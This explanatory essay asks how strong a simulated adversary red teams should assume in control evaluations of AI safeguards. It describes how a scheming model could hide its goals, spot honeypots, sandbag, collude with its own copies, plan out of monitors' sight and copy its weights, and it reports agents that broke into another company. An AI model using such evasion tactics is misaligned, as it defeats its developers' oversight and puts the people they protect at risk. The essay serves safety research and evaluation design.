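# How strong an adversary should red teams assume when testing safeguards against misaligned AI?

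## What does a red team test when it plays a misaligned model?

A control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI model. The red team makes the model act as an adversary, and the developer checks whether the safeguards stop it from doing harm. The blue team designs and defends those safeguards. The arrangement comes from computer security, where companies hire people to probe their systems for weaknesses before a real attacker does, but in a control evaluation the simulated attacker is the company's own model.

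The result depends heavily on the red team's knowledge, time and tools. A team that knows exactly how the defence works, has unlimited attempts and uses a more capable model than the one being tested will beat most safeguards, while a team with an afternoon and vague instructions will beat few. Developers use these tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, so someone has to choose how strong a red team to assume between those extremes and justify the choice.

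### Why treat the model as a possible adversary

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment as a difference between an AI system's objectives and those its developers intended. Scheming is the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. A scheming model hides its goals, cooperates while people are watching, and acts on those goals when the risk of detection is low or the gain is worth the risk. It might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a server it controls, or secretly sabotage safety research that its developer has asked it to do.

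Soto's talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, starts from the case where a model is capable enough to bring about some bad outcome if it tried, and the developer cannot rule out that it would try. The developer can still ask whether the attempt would succeed. That question is relevant even to people who don't believe that the particular model is scheming.

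Developers cannot easily avoid the second condition at present. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), states that there are not yet reliable methods for assessing how misaligned a model is. OpenAI concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Anthropic described the same position in a hypothetical scenario from 2024, in which developers may have circumstantial evidence, or just a prior belief, that their model is not strategically deceptive, but no simple argument for that claim.

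Developers watch how a model behaves, in part by setting up honeypots, staged situations that offer a misaligned model something it would want, such as a chance to reduce its own oversight. Balesni and colleagues give three reasons why a schemer might not act in a honeypot. It might recognize the test. It might think the situation is real but decide that the opportunity isn't worth the risk. Or it might act on good opportunities so rarely, say one time in 10,000, that a short period of testing would probably miss the behavior, even though it would show up in a long deployment. At that rate, a model would have about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 convincing honeypots without acting, but it would act about 100 times over a million real opportunities.

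Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's finding that in some scenarios its models noticed they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more consistently than its researchers believe. This isn't evidence that any given model is scheming, but a model with good goals can leave the same test record as one that is behaving well while it waits for a chance to misbehave.

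A developer can also test safeguards against misbehaviour that has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI described replaying, with new safeguards running, a small set of internal deployment environments where a model had earlier taken misaligned actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence about models that misbehave in familiar ways. But a replay doesn't include an opponent that looks for what the new monitor would miss, as a scheming model would. To test safeguards against that kind of opponent, a developer has to create one.

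### One control evaluation from start to finish

Shah and colleagues use the example of a coding assistant. Suppose a company wants a model to write and edit its internal software.

The blue team first sets out its control measures, which are safeguards meant to prevent harm even if the model is trying to cause it. For the coding assistant, these might include having a weaker model that the company trusts read every code change, having people examine what it flags, and limiting which systems the assistant can reach. The blue team also has to explain why it thinks these measures would be enough.

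Then the red team turns the assistant into an adversary. It can prompt the model, giving it written instructions to pursue a harmful goal, or fine-tune it, training it further on chosen examples. The test uses a harmless stand-in for a real disaster. For example, the assistant might try to slip a flaw into code that nobody will run.

The red and blue teams run the test in a copy of the company's working system or in an environment built to resemble it. The assistant receives ordinary programming tasks and pursues its hidden goal alongside them, while the control measures operate as they would in normal use. The testers count how often these measures fail to stop the stand-in harm. In the version that Balesni and colleagues propose, the blue team repairs its safeguards after a failure and the red team attacks again, with a judge ruling on whether each attack was fair. The rounds end when the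 red team has no further proposal that the judge accepts.

Soto gives three reasons to red-team a deployment even though research papers already report which safeguards work. Any real deployment differs from the published experiments in many small ways, the developer may be unsure what its own model knows and can do, and some failures, such as the theft of the model's weights, are irreversible.

Even a test on a perfect copy of the deployed system needs invented inputs, which will not quite match what the model sees in use. The organisers also have to decide which models the red team may control. If the monitor is a capable AI model, it might be misaligned too and collude with the model it watches, so a cautious test lets the red team control both. The red team has to leave alone any model so small that nobody seriously suspects it of competent scheming. Soto says his field does not yet have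 a clear line between models the red team may control and those it may not.

### What the result says about the overall risk

Control evaluations usually support a larger argument called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes their history in safety-critical industries. Safety cases for AI are still immature. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

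Balesni and colleagues organise a safety case about scheming around a product of three probabilities:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula multiplies the chance that the model has the ability to scheme, the chance that a model with this ability would use it, and the chance that a model that schemes causes the outcome the developer wants to prevent. All three probabilities cover the model's whole lifecycle, including training and use inside the company. Balesni and colleagues offer the formula to organize the reasoning, and they warn that numbers produced by current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

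Invented numbers can still show what a control evaluation contributes.

| Invented case | Can scheme | Will scheme, if able | Unacceptable outcome, if scheming | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Better safeguards, same model | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Better safeguards, model more inclined to scheme | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.009 |

Better safeguards cut the risk tenfold between the top two rows, and a control evaluation could detect that improvement, but it could not distinguish the bottom two rows. The red team supplied the hostile intent, so the model's hostility during the test is not evidence of whether it would turn hostile unprompted. The bottom row is riskier than the top one, despite much better safeguards, only because its model is more likely to turn hostile unprompted, and the test doesn't measure that probability.

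This limitation is also what makes the method attractive, because a developer with no idea how likely its model is to scheme can assume that it will and still have an upper bound on the risk. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the product in the bottom two rows cannot exceed 0.03, whatever the ability and the inclination to scheme turn out to be.

The ceiling is only as reliable as the red team, though. The formula requires the probability that the model would succeed if it schemed, but the test measures how often the red team's adversary succeeded. If the red team succeeded 3% of the time and the real model would have succeeded 30% of the time, the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, and the test results don't reveal the error. Balesni and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the red team is better than the model at subverting the control measures. They add that they know of no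 strategy for reliably demonstrating this.

Developers already split their arguments along roughly these lines. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undiscovered severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that catastrophic harm from undiscovered pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The match with the formula is loose, since skill at acting covertly affects both whether a model can scheme and whether its scheming would work. A control evaluation most directly tests the claim about mitigation, which Anthropic states more cautiously than the other two.

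### Three ways to be a stronger red team

An affordance is anything the red team is allowed to know, use or do in the test. People who call for a "stronger" red team may have different affordances in mind.

A red team may know more about the safeguards than the model it plays does. It can read the company's security protocols and study how the monitor works, while a deployed model may have to guess. Shah and colleagues give full knowledge of the safeguards to red teams that play human misusers, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. They also mention loosening the thresholds at which safeguards react, which makes the attack easier by weakening the defence rather than strengthening the adversary. That difference matters when someone later asks which opponent the safeguards withstood.

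A red team can fail, work out why, and try again for weeks. Balesni and colleagues expect that a deployed model mostly could not, because the safeguards would probably catch its failures. They add that under some designs a failed attempt could go unnoticed for a long while. Suppose an attack works 3% of the time. If the first failure exposes the model, its chance of success is 3%. If failures go unnoticed and the model can make ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 26%.

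Finally, the red team can use a more capable model. The team might train the model under test in new skills, or have other AI systems help plan the attack. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet or escape the security boundaries of its research systems, so that the test reflects the abilities of the models those systems have to contain.

These advantages require different evidence. A model's potential knowledge depends on the documents and systems it can reach, and the number of attempts it would get depends on how the safeguards respond to a failure. Its abilities have to be measured, which requires elicitation, the use of prompting, tools or training to bring out a model's full ability. A red team can also turn one advantage into another. If people spend a month writing a detailed plan of attack and the model only has to carry it out, the red team has used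 time to produce an adversary that plans better than the model does. If a test report describes the red team only as "strong", readers can't tell which advantages it had or whether the model would have them too.

### Caution and over-pessimism

A conservative assumption is chosen so that, if it is wrong, the real risk is lower than the estimate. For example, it is conservative to assume that the model knows every detail of its monitoring when it probably knows only some. Over-pessimism means assuming the adversary has abilities that good evidence rules out, which has downsides but adds little or no safety.

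Soto gives a borderline case. Suppose capability tests that account for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) show that the model certainly lacks some skill, but a red team fine-tunes the skill into the model and attacks with it. Soto would probably not permit this, because the red team would then be too strong. If the tests had been brief, or the model had some way to hide the skill, the same fine-tuning would be a reasonable precaution. Whether an affordance is over-pessimistic therefore depends on how good the evidence is that the model lacks the corresponding ability.

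Shah and colleagues are willing to give red teams "unrealistic advantages" in worst-case tests, hoping to face stronger attacks than would occur in the real world. They also note that stress tests are better at establishing vulnerabilities than guarantees. Safeguards that hold against a very well-equipped red team have passed a hard test, but if that team wins, the developer still doesn't know whether the model could have done the same. A poorly equipped team's wins are informative, while its failures are little evidence that the safeguards work.

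If the developer tests against too strong an adversary, it may adopt safeguards that make the model slow, expensive or useless, or hold back a model that was safe to use. It may also approve safeguards that the model could defeat, if the adversary in the test was too weak. The developer therefore wants a safety margin, a gap between the adversary that the safeguards withstand and the strongest adversary that the model could plausibly be, but each increase in that margin has drawbacks.

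## Why assume an adversary stronger than the model?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI control organisation Redwood Research, usually gives the red team in his experiments a large advantage, with knowledge and planning time that the real model may never have. He defends this practice in *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, where he also explains why he is less keen on it than he used to be.

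### Free planning, tested execution

His assumptions fall into four groups:

- The model wants to defeat the safeguards all the time, not just now and then.
- It knows exactly which safeguards are in use, and a lot about the kind of work it will receive.
- It is very good at working out how to get past the safeguards, and it can do this without leaving any reasoning that people could read.
- All its copies follow one coordinated plan, and they stick to it precisely.

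Shlegeris tests how well the model can carry out the actions its plan requires, rather than assuming it can do them arbitrarily well. While preparing, the red team can study the kinds of task the model will face, practise against the monitor and calculate the best way for the model to behave. But the red team never sees the particular tasks in the final test, where the model has to adapt the plan and produce every attack itself.

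In Redwood's original control experiment, the researchers built software around a model so that it wrote code with hidden flaws, and they counted how often those flaws got past every safeguard. Some did, so if the researchers had assumed a perfect adversary, they would have had to call the safeguards worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 attempts out of 500 succeed. The estimated success rate is then 2%, whereas a perfect adversary would produce one of those ten outputs every time and have a success rate of 100%.

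Shlegeris expects developers to eventually build AI systems that are too capable for this approach. He thinks they will first build systems that are dangerous and extremely useful but still controllable, and he intends control evaluations for those. He accepts that refusing to build or deploy any very capable model that might be misaligned would be more conservative, but he prefers his approach because he thinks it is much more achievable politically.

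Shlegeris has suggested calling these tests "black-box plan-conservative control evaluations". "Black-box" means that the testers judge the model by what it does, without looking at its internal workings. "Plan-conservative" means that the tests are pessimistic about the model's plan but not about its skill in carrying it out. Plan and execution can be hard to separate, though. If the red team discovers a trick that works almost everywhere and teaches it to the model, the model has little left to execute, and the test may greatly overestimate its skill. Shlegeris counts this among the method's unsolved problems.

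### If the safeguards stop a stronger adversary

Shlegeris's main argument is that safeguards which work under his assumptions would also be enough if the assumptions turned out to be false. This is easy to state exactly. Let A be the set of attacks that the real model could carry out, and let B be a larger set, containing all of A, that the red team could carry out. For a given set of safeguards, write s(x) for the chance that attack x succeeds. Then

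max s(x) over A ≤ max s(x) over B

because the best attack in A is also in B. If the best attack in B succeeds 3% of the time, the real model cannot do better than 3%.

The inequality holds only if B contains everything in A, and a generous list of permissions doesn't guarantee this. A red team might have full knowledge of the safeguards but train its model badly, and the adversary in the test would then know more than the real model but write worse attacks. The red team also has to find the best attack in B, or one close to it. With a week to work and fifty things it is allowed to try, it may well miss an attack that the real model would have found.

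Knowledge can make some adversaries less dangerous. A schemer that knows how closely people are watching may decide to wait, while a badly informed one attacks and succeeds by luck. Control evaluations address this by telling the red team to maximise the chance of harm, so the adversary in the test holds back only when waiting helps it later. A developer who argued that the risk of detection would deter its model from attacking could not use the inequality in this way.

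There is a bigger problem when safeguards compete for one budget. The inequality compares two adversaries facing the same safeguards. It does not tell a developer which safeguards to buy. Suppose the developer can afford either more human review or a system in which copies of the model check each other's work, and the second option fails if the copies coordinate. These figures are invented:

| What the developer buys | Attack success if the copies can coordinate | Attack success if they cannot |
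|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 20% |
| More human review | 20% | 10% |
| Copies that check each other | 40% | 2% |

A developer who assumes the copies can coordinate will choose human review, because mutual checking then appears to achieve nothing. But if p is the probability that the copies can coordinate, the expected attack success rate is 0.20p + 0.10(1 − p) with human review and 0.40p + 0.02(1 − p) with mutual checking, so mutual checking is better whenever p is below about 29%. Choosing human review gives the developer a valid upper bound of 20% on the risk, but if the copies can't coordinate, attacks will succeed 10% of the time instead of 2%.

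So the argument for assuming a stronger adversary works for approving a finished set of safeguards but is unreliable for choosing between sets. Shlegeris acknowledges that conservative tests undervalue some techniques that are easy to implement. For dangerously capable models, he would spend most of the effort under conservative assumptions, then use his judgement to give those techniques extra weight.

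### How plausible the assumed abilities are

Shlegeris argues that each assumption about the adversary could turn out to be true, or close enough to true, while control is still useful.

The best argument for assuming a stronger adversary concerns its knowledge of the safeguards. Models learn from public text, including news reports and research papers about safety measures. A company may also train its model on its own software and strategy to make it a better worker. Some safeguards are visible in use, and a capable model might guess others by asking what a sensible company would do. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kyle O'Brien, who works on pretraining (the stage of training in which models learn from large collections of text), says future models will learn from detailed post-mortems of that incident unless developers filter the data.

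Developers can partly address this by filtering training data. O'Brien and his colleagues trained language models from scratch, with and without text about ways to subvert safeguards and the defences against them. The filtered models knew significantly less about the subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. An older proposal, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, had predicted that filtering could bring large safety gains with almost no loss of general ability. The experiment supports this approach, but it covers only one of the routes on Shlegeris's list. A model can still read the documents of the organization using it, or notice when something replaces its output.

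Shlegeris thinks that planning is usually not that hard. He estimates that someone with an IQ of 140 who knows mathematics and game theory could often find a near-optimal strategy in under an hour for the safeguards he expects to use. It is harder for a model to do an hour's worth of thinking where nobody can read it. Shlegeris suggests three possibilities. The model might do the thinking in a single forward pass, which is one run of the computation that produces its next piece of text. Researchers might develop models that reason internally in a form other than language, although he wrote that this did not yet work very well. Or a model might form a plan somewhere out of sight and later absorb it through training.

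He is least confident about coordination. He thinks wildly superintelligent systems could probably recognise each other's signals without people noticing, but he is "very unsure" about models only as smart as a top human expert with an hour to think. Ordinary training doesn't obviously teach this ability, though it doesn't look especially difficult either.

If developers train their models against scheming, they are likely to remove the clumsy schemers first. A model that still schemes after such training is more likely to be competent at it, so a red team that bases any of its assumptions on an average schemer would be preparing for a weaker adversary than the one it is likely to face.

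Still, four assumptions can each be plausible but unlikely to all hold at once. If each had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be about a 6% chance that all four were true. They aren't independent, because a more capable model is more likely to have all of these abilities, so the real figure should be higher. Shlegeris himself doesn't believe that most of the risk from misalignment lies in situations where every assumption holds. The earliest catastrophic risk may come from less coherent models, and he wants other research to deal with those.

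### Measuring less, and arguing about less

Another reason to grant these abilities is that nobody knows how to measure them well. Testers can find out whether a model can write code with hidden flaws by training it on many examples and then giving it new ones. This works less well for strategic planning, because there may be only a handful of good ideas for defeating a given set of safeguards. Once a model has learned them, testers have nothing new to try it on. Training a model to coordinate with its copies might create the ability that testers wanted to measure.

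Redwood's *Subversion Strategy Eval* tested how well models plan, so this ability can be measured to some extent. But Shlegeris doubts that such tests will support strong conclusions about future models. Unless research advances substantially, he expects developers will have to guess from a model's general performance.

That is a good but temporary reason for caution. Developers often can't yet get good evidence that a model lacks one of these abilities. If someone invents a reliable test of coordination and a model clearly fails it, a red team will need a different justification to keep assuming perfect coordination.

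Shlegeris also likes the simplicity of the contest, which produces a single success rate for the best plan the red team could find. If developers could instead argue that their model plans badly or knows too little, they would have many more ways to be wrong. They might make a deliberately misleading argument, or run several weak experiments and report the one that happened to look reassuring. If each experiment has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the model lacks some ability, a developer who runs ten independent experiments has about a 40% chance of getting at least one such result.

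Conservative assumptions remove that temptation, but they don't ensure that the red team works hard. A company could give its red team every permission on the list, staff it with two overworked engineers, and report a very low success rate for its attacks. The assumptions also don't settle some judgements, such as which monitoring models the developer may trust, and Shlegeris now thinks the gain in simplicity is smaller than he first believed.

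He originally hoped that regulators could use the same contest. A government that wanted companies to avoid a substantial risk of AI takeover could name one test procedure that was sufficient to show safety and not too burdensome. Companies could not then get around the requirement by presenting evidence that outsiders find hard to interpret. The proposal suits regulators because they usually know less about a model than its developer does, and they would not have to settle a dispute about what the model secretly understands. But it depends on a regulator being willing to impose such a test, and that condition was a large part of why he changed his mind.

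### What cryptographers assume about the enemy

Shlegeris bases the assumption that the model knows its safeguards on a rule from cryptography. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains that one of them was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. The modern principle is that security must depend only on the choice of key, the secret that lets the intended reader decode a message, and that designers should treat everything else as public. They don't have to publish the method. Petitcolas points out elsewhere that designers only have to consider it public while they are creating it.

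The mathematician Claude Shannon restated the idea as "the enemy knows the system". His reasons in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) are close to Shlegeris's. The assumption made the problem mathematically tractable, and it was "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since anyone who uses a cipher must expect the enemy to find out how it works eventually. Shannon compared the assumption to game theory, where the analysis assumes that the opponent discovers one's strategy.

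Cryptographers do assume limits on some of the attacker's abilities, however. As Pavlovic (2011) recounts in *Gaming security by obscurity*, Shannon sought security against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but Diffie and Hellman, whose work led to modern cryptography, assumed that the attacker's computing power was limited. The field still assumes that the attacker knows the system and, tacitly, that the attacker will find any practical way to break it. Control evaluations similarly make generous assumptions about the adversary's knowledge and planning but set a measured limit on its execution. Pavlovic asks why cryptographers take account of attackers' limited computing power but not their limited ingenuity. A developer could likewise ask why control evaluations assume that a model plans almost perfectly.

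The analogy with ciphers is weaker in other places. If the enemy learns how a cipher works, its users remain safe as long as the key stays secret, and they can quickly replace a stolen key. A monitor that reads a coding assistant's work has no exact equivalent of a key. The nearest thing may be a random choice of which actions people will inspect, which the model cannot know in advance however well it understands the rules. But unlike a good cipher, which protects every message, random inspection leaves some actions unchecked.

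Developers may also have more control over what their adversary learns. Shlegeris grants that companies might be much better at limiting the information that reaches their AIs than the United States was at keeping information from the Kremlin. Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) addresses a disagreement between computer security experts, who tend to believe that there is no security through obscurity, and military experts, who believe that loose lips sink ships. According to CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, Swire concludes that secrecy doesn't help much when attackers can probe a system easily, and makes more sense when probing is difficult or impossible. A model that loses its access after one suspicious move cannot easily probe its safeguards, but it hardly needs to if it can learn about its monitoring during ordinary work.

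Another argument against obscurity is that openness helps well-meaning researchers find flaws and get them fixed. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, modeled this mathematically, with good and bad hackers choosing which systems to examine. Closed systems take more effort to examine, and bad hackers are usually more willing to make that effort because they gain more from a flaw. With enough hackers, someone who will exploit a flaw is more likely to find it first in a closed system than in an open one. Park and Park consider their conditions realistic for ordinary software, which many people might examine. But a company's internal safeguards may attract few outside researchers even if the company describes them openly, and anything it publishes for those researchers can end up in the training data of its next model.

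Much of cryptography is about keeping outsiders out, but Shlegeris (2025), in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, treats AI systems as potential insider threats. An insider probably knows how the organisation works, which supports assuming that the adversary does too. Yet Pavlovic argues that having the attacker inside can help the defenders. They have to guard every way into a fortress, but once an attacker is inside, they can catch it by noticing any one sign it fails to hide.

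Finally, Kerckhoffs wanted ease of use as well as security. His last requirement was that using the system involve no mental strain or long list of rules. Many people use well-designed public ciphers every day without noticing, but safeguards strong enough for Shlegeris's adversary may need many skilled people to read a lot of code.

### Why Shlegeris became less enthusiastic

Shlegeris now thinks that about half of AI control research should make these conservative assumptions. His view concerns how the field should divide its effort, not how much a particular company should allow its red team. He had become less enthusiastic about the assumptions over the previous year, mostly because he no longer thought AI companies were very likely to make safety cases that outsiders could follow and check. The assumptions are especially useful for such safety cases, so they lose much of their value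 if nobody makes one.

He had become more pessimistic about strong regulation, and he reported that all the AI companies considered his level of caution too burdensome. If AI that surpasses human abilities arrives within five years, he thinks it more likely than not that no leading company will follow a plan backed by clear evidence that it would keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year. He would still consider it reasonable, if there were enough political will, to make companies use all of his assumptions when they evaluate safety. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentioned about 40 measures that didn't seem that hard and would probably remove much of the problem. But he had "updated drastically downward" on how many of them companies had the time or willingness to adopt.

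Leading developers have since begun shipping systems that resemble control, and outside organisations are beginning to evaluate them, according to *ControlConf 2026*, a report on a conference about AI control. Developers now publish arguments about risk too, but these may not meet Shlegeris's standard. A later post by Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman on the Redwood Research blog is titled *Gemini 4 safety reports don't demonstrate low loss-of-control risk*.

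Shlegeris also regrets that he and his colleagues used the word "control" both for the general aim of making catastrophe less likely if a model schemes and for the specific kind of test that makes all of these conservative assumptions. A developer can assume a weaker adversary when pursuing the general aim, and also when estimating the last factor in the formula from Balesni and colleagues. One reader of the essay replied that conservative assumptions are not unique to control, because developers could also use them to test their methods for supervising a model's training. Another argued that even a safeguard that defeats a very skilled schemer does little good unless everyone who ought to use it does, including the least scrupulous developers, who will not adopt one that interferes with their profits.

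## What does it cost to assume too strong an adversary?

Assuming too strong an adversary does little harm if the developer's cheap safeguards defeat it. Nuclear engineers sometimes make a similar assumption, treating every radioactive source in a group as though it were the strongest one to shorten the analysis. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, recommends this shortcut as long as it doesn't lead to onerous precautions for the weaker sources. Assuming too strong an adversary does more harm when the cheap safeguards fail the test and the developer has to pay for stronger ones or restrict what the model may do.

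### Human review

Suppose a monitor gives each of a model's actions a suspicion score, and people review every action that scores above a threshold. A clumsy attacker's actions get high scores, so the developer can set the threshold high and still catch them. If the red team's adversary is better at making harmful actions look ordinary, the developer has to lower the threshold, and most of the extra actions people review are harmless.

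In this invented example, a coding assistant performs 100,000 actions a day and each review takes ten minutes.

| Assumed adversary | Share reviewed | Actions reviewed a day | Hours of review a day | Reviewers, at six hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.5% | 500 | about 83 | 14 |
| Stronger | 5% | 5,000 | about 833 | 139 |

Assuming the stronger adversary requires hiring 125 more people who can read code well enough to spot a deliberately hidden flaw. If each of the assistant's actions saves an engineer one minute, the assistant saves about 1,667 hours a day. Review uses up 5% of that time if we assume the weaker adversary and half of it if we assume the stronger one.

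Assuming a stronger adversary also delays work, because more tasks stop for review. If a task takes 50 actions and flags are randomly distributed across actions, about 22% of tasks stop at least once under the weaker assumption and about 92% under the stronger one. Real flags would probably cluster on unusual tasks, so fewer tasks would stop, but those would stop more often. The developer could let the work continue and review it afterwards, but that wouldn't prevent irreversible harm. It could also bar the assistant from the systems where its actions need the most checking and have people do that work instead.

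### Computing and delay

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's strengthened monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing used to run the models. The overhead varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads. OpenAI published the estimate in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities.

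In OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more computing. This saves money because the investigators examine only part of the activity, but the saving shrinks if the developer has to escalate more of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detectors use 2% as much computing as the activity they monitor, and the investigators use nine times as much as the activity they examine. Monitoring then adds 20% to the computing bill if 2% of the activity is escalated, and 92% if 10% is.

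eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the cost as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high. A developer that adds 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of monitored work uses 120 in total, so monitoring takes a sixth of it, and less if the cluster also does work that nobody monitors.

Delay may have hurt OpenAI more than the expense of computing did. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold when the post was published. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. The company was moving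 safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the pause had delayed safety research too.

False alarms can also stop work. When OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A developer that makes its monitors more sensitive to catch a stronger adversary should expect more of these interruptions.

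OpenAI's 20% overhead shows that strong safeguards are expensive even for a company with good reason to want them. It doesn't show that OpenAI was too pessimistic, since its agents had just broken into another company. The 20% covers all of OpenAI's reasons for monitoring, so it is an upper limit on the monitoring compute the company could have saved by assuming a weaker adversary. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the overhead, while Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. A company that is more cautious than its competitors may have to absorb the cost alone.

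The people who choose the assumptions may not be the ones who suffer when the assumed adversary is too strong. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration puts far too much weight on the error of approving a harmful drug compared with that of holding back a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. A red team or an AI regulator could easily develop the same habit. A company's managers have the opposite incentive, since they lose money during every week of delay.

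### Safeguards that look worthless

Suppose three monitors would miss 2%, 10% and 40% of the real model's attacks, but the red team's adversary gets past all three every time. The test results are identical, so they give the developer no reason to prefer the first monitor or to use any of them. The developer might shelve the model, or it might decide that the test is unreasonable and deploy the model without a monitor.

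Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle, which require regulation even without proof that an activity is likely to cause significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that such a principle "leads in no directions at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Shelving a model also creates risks if the model would have helped with safety research or if its customers move to a less careful developer.

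In his essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris lists three safeguards that he thinks offer very good value but that his own kind of test underrates. One is untrusted monitoring, such as having copies of the model check each other's work. This may work even if the copies are able to collude, provided they sometimes don't. Another is reading the model's internal activity for signs that it is attempting something drastic. Black-box tests can't measure how well this works, so he wants a specialised method for evaluating it. OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that read internal activity. A developer with a system like this that relied only on black-box tests couldn't estimate how effective its first line of defence was.

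A third option is to audit the model's behaviour before deployment. An adversary that always recognises an audit and behaves well during it will pass, so assuming one makes auditing look useless. But a real model might fail the audit, and the developer would then learn something important for very little money.

Shlegeris also concedes that researchers sometimes work out a better strategy than any model could. In *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*, he and his colleagues studied an AI that chooses how often to attack. The developer notices and restricts it if it attacks too often, but it does little harm if it attacks too rarely. To find the best rate, they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Finding it took a complicated numerical routine running on specialised chips. Shlegeris writes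 that it is "basically absurd" to think the AI could solve the problem in its head, and that it felt a bit silly to spend so much time and money on it. But he knows of no other assumption about the AI's strategy that is nearly as principled.

How much a red team exaggerates the danger by assuming an optimal attacker depends on how much a real attacker's mistakes would reduce the harm it does. Suppose the harm is proportional to r × e^(−r), where r is the attack rate divided by the best possible rate. An attacker that chooses half the best rate still does 82% of the maximum harm, and one that chooses double the best rate does 74%, so the optimal strategy is a good approximation for an attacker that guesses the rate roughly right. But an attacker that chooses ten times the best rate does only about 0.1% of the maximum harm. If real models are likely to misjudge that badly, assuming the optimal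 strategy makes them look far more dangerous than they are.

### Five assumptions at once

If Shlegeris's four assumptions were each 50% likely and independent of the others, all four would hold about 6% of the time. Adding a fifth assumption of the same kind would lower that to about 3%. But if the five were always either all true or all false, the chance that they all hold would be 50%, sixteen times as high, even though each assumption would be no more likely than before.

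Real models probably fall between these extremes. Imagine that the red team assumes five abilities, that a model is equally likely to be strong or weak in general, and that a strong model has a 90% chance of having each ability while a weak one has a 10% chance. Each ability still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of having all five is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

which is about ten times the figure for independent abilities. A developer that granted all five would be preparing for a fairly likely opponent. With independent abilities, it would be paying for safeguards against a combination that occurs about once in 32 cases.

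When abilities are correlated, a developer can also learn about the others by measuring one. If a reliable test shows that the model in this example lacks one of the abilities, the model is probably weak in general, and the chance that it has all of the other four falls from 33% to 7%. If the test shows that it has the ability, the chance rises to 59%. If the abilities were independent, the chance would be 6% whatever the test showed.

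Only some of Shlegeris's assumptions depend on general ability. Planning well and reasoning out of sight probably improve together as models become more capable, but a model's knowledge of its safeguards depends largely on what it can read, and its persistence in attacking them depends partly on its motives. Multiplying the assumptions' probabilities as though they were independent would therefore be a mistake, and so would assuming that a very capable model must have every advantage on the list.

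Engineers who study earthquake risks at nuclear plants have the same difficulty. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu write that the field has long relied on simple assumptions, such as treating component failures as fully independent or fully dependent. They warn that these assumptions can hide important sources of risk or overstate conservatism, and they propose a practical way to handle partial correlation between failures.

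### Compounded caution in cancer regulation

Regulators of cancer-causing chemicals argued in the 1980s about how cautious their assumptions should be. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser objected to American agencies choosing a high estimate at each step of a risk calculation. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. Some of the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates assumed that a person spent their whole life at the most polluted spot, without leaving even for work or school. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts considered two possible values for each of three factors, and the resulting risk estimates varied by a factor of 35,000.

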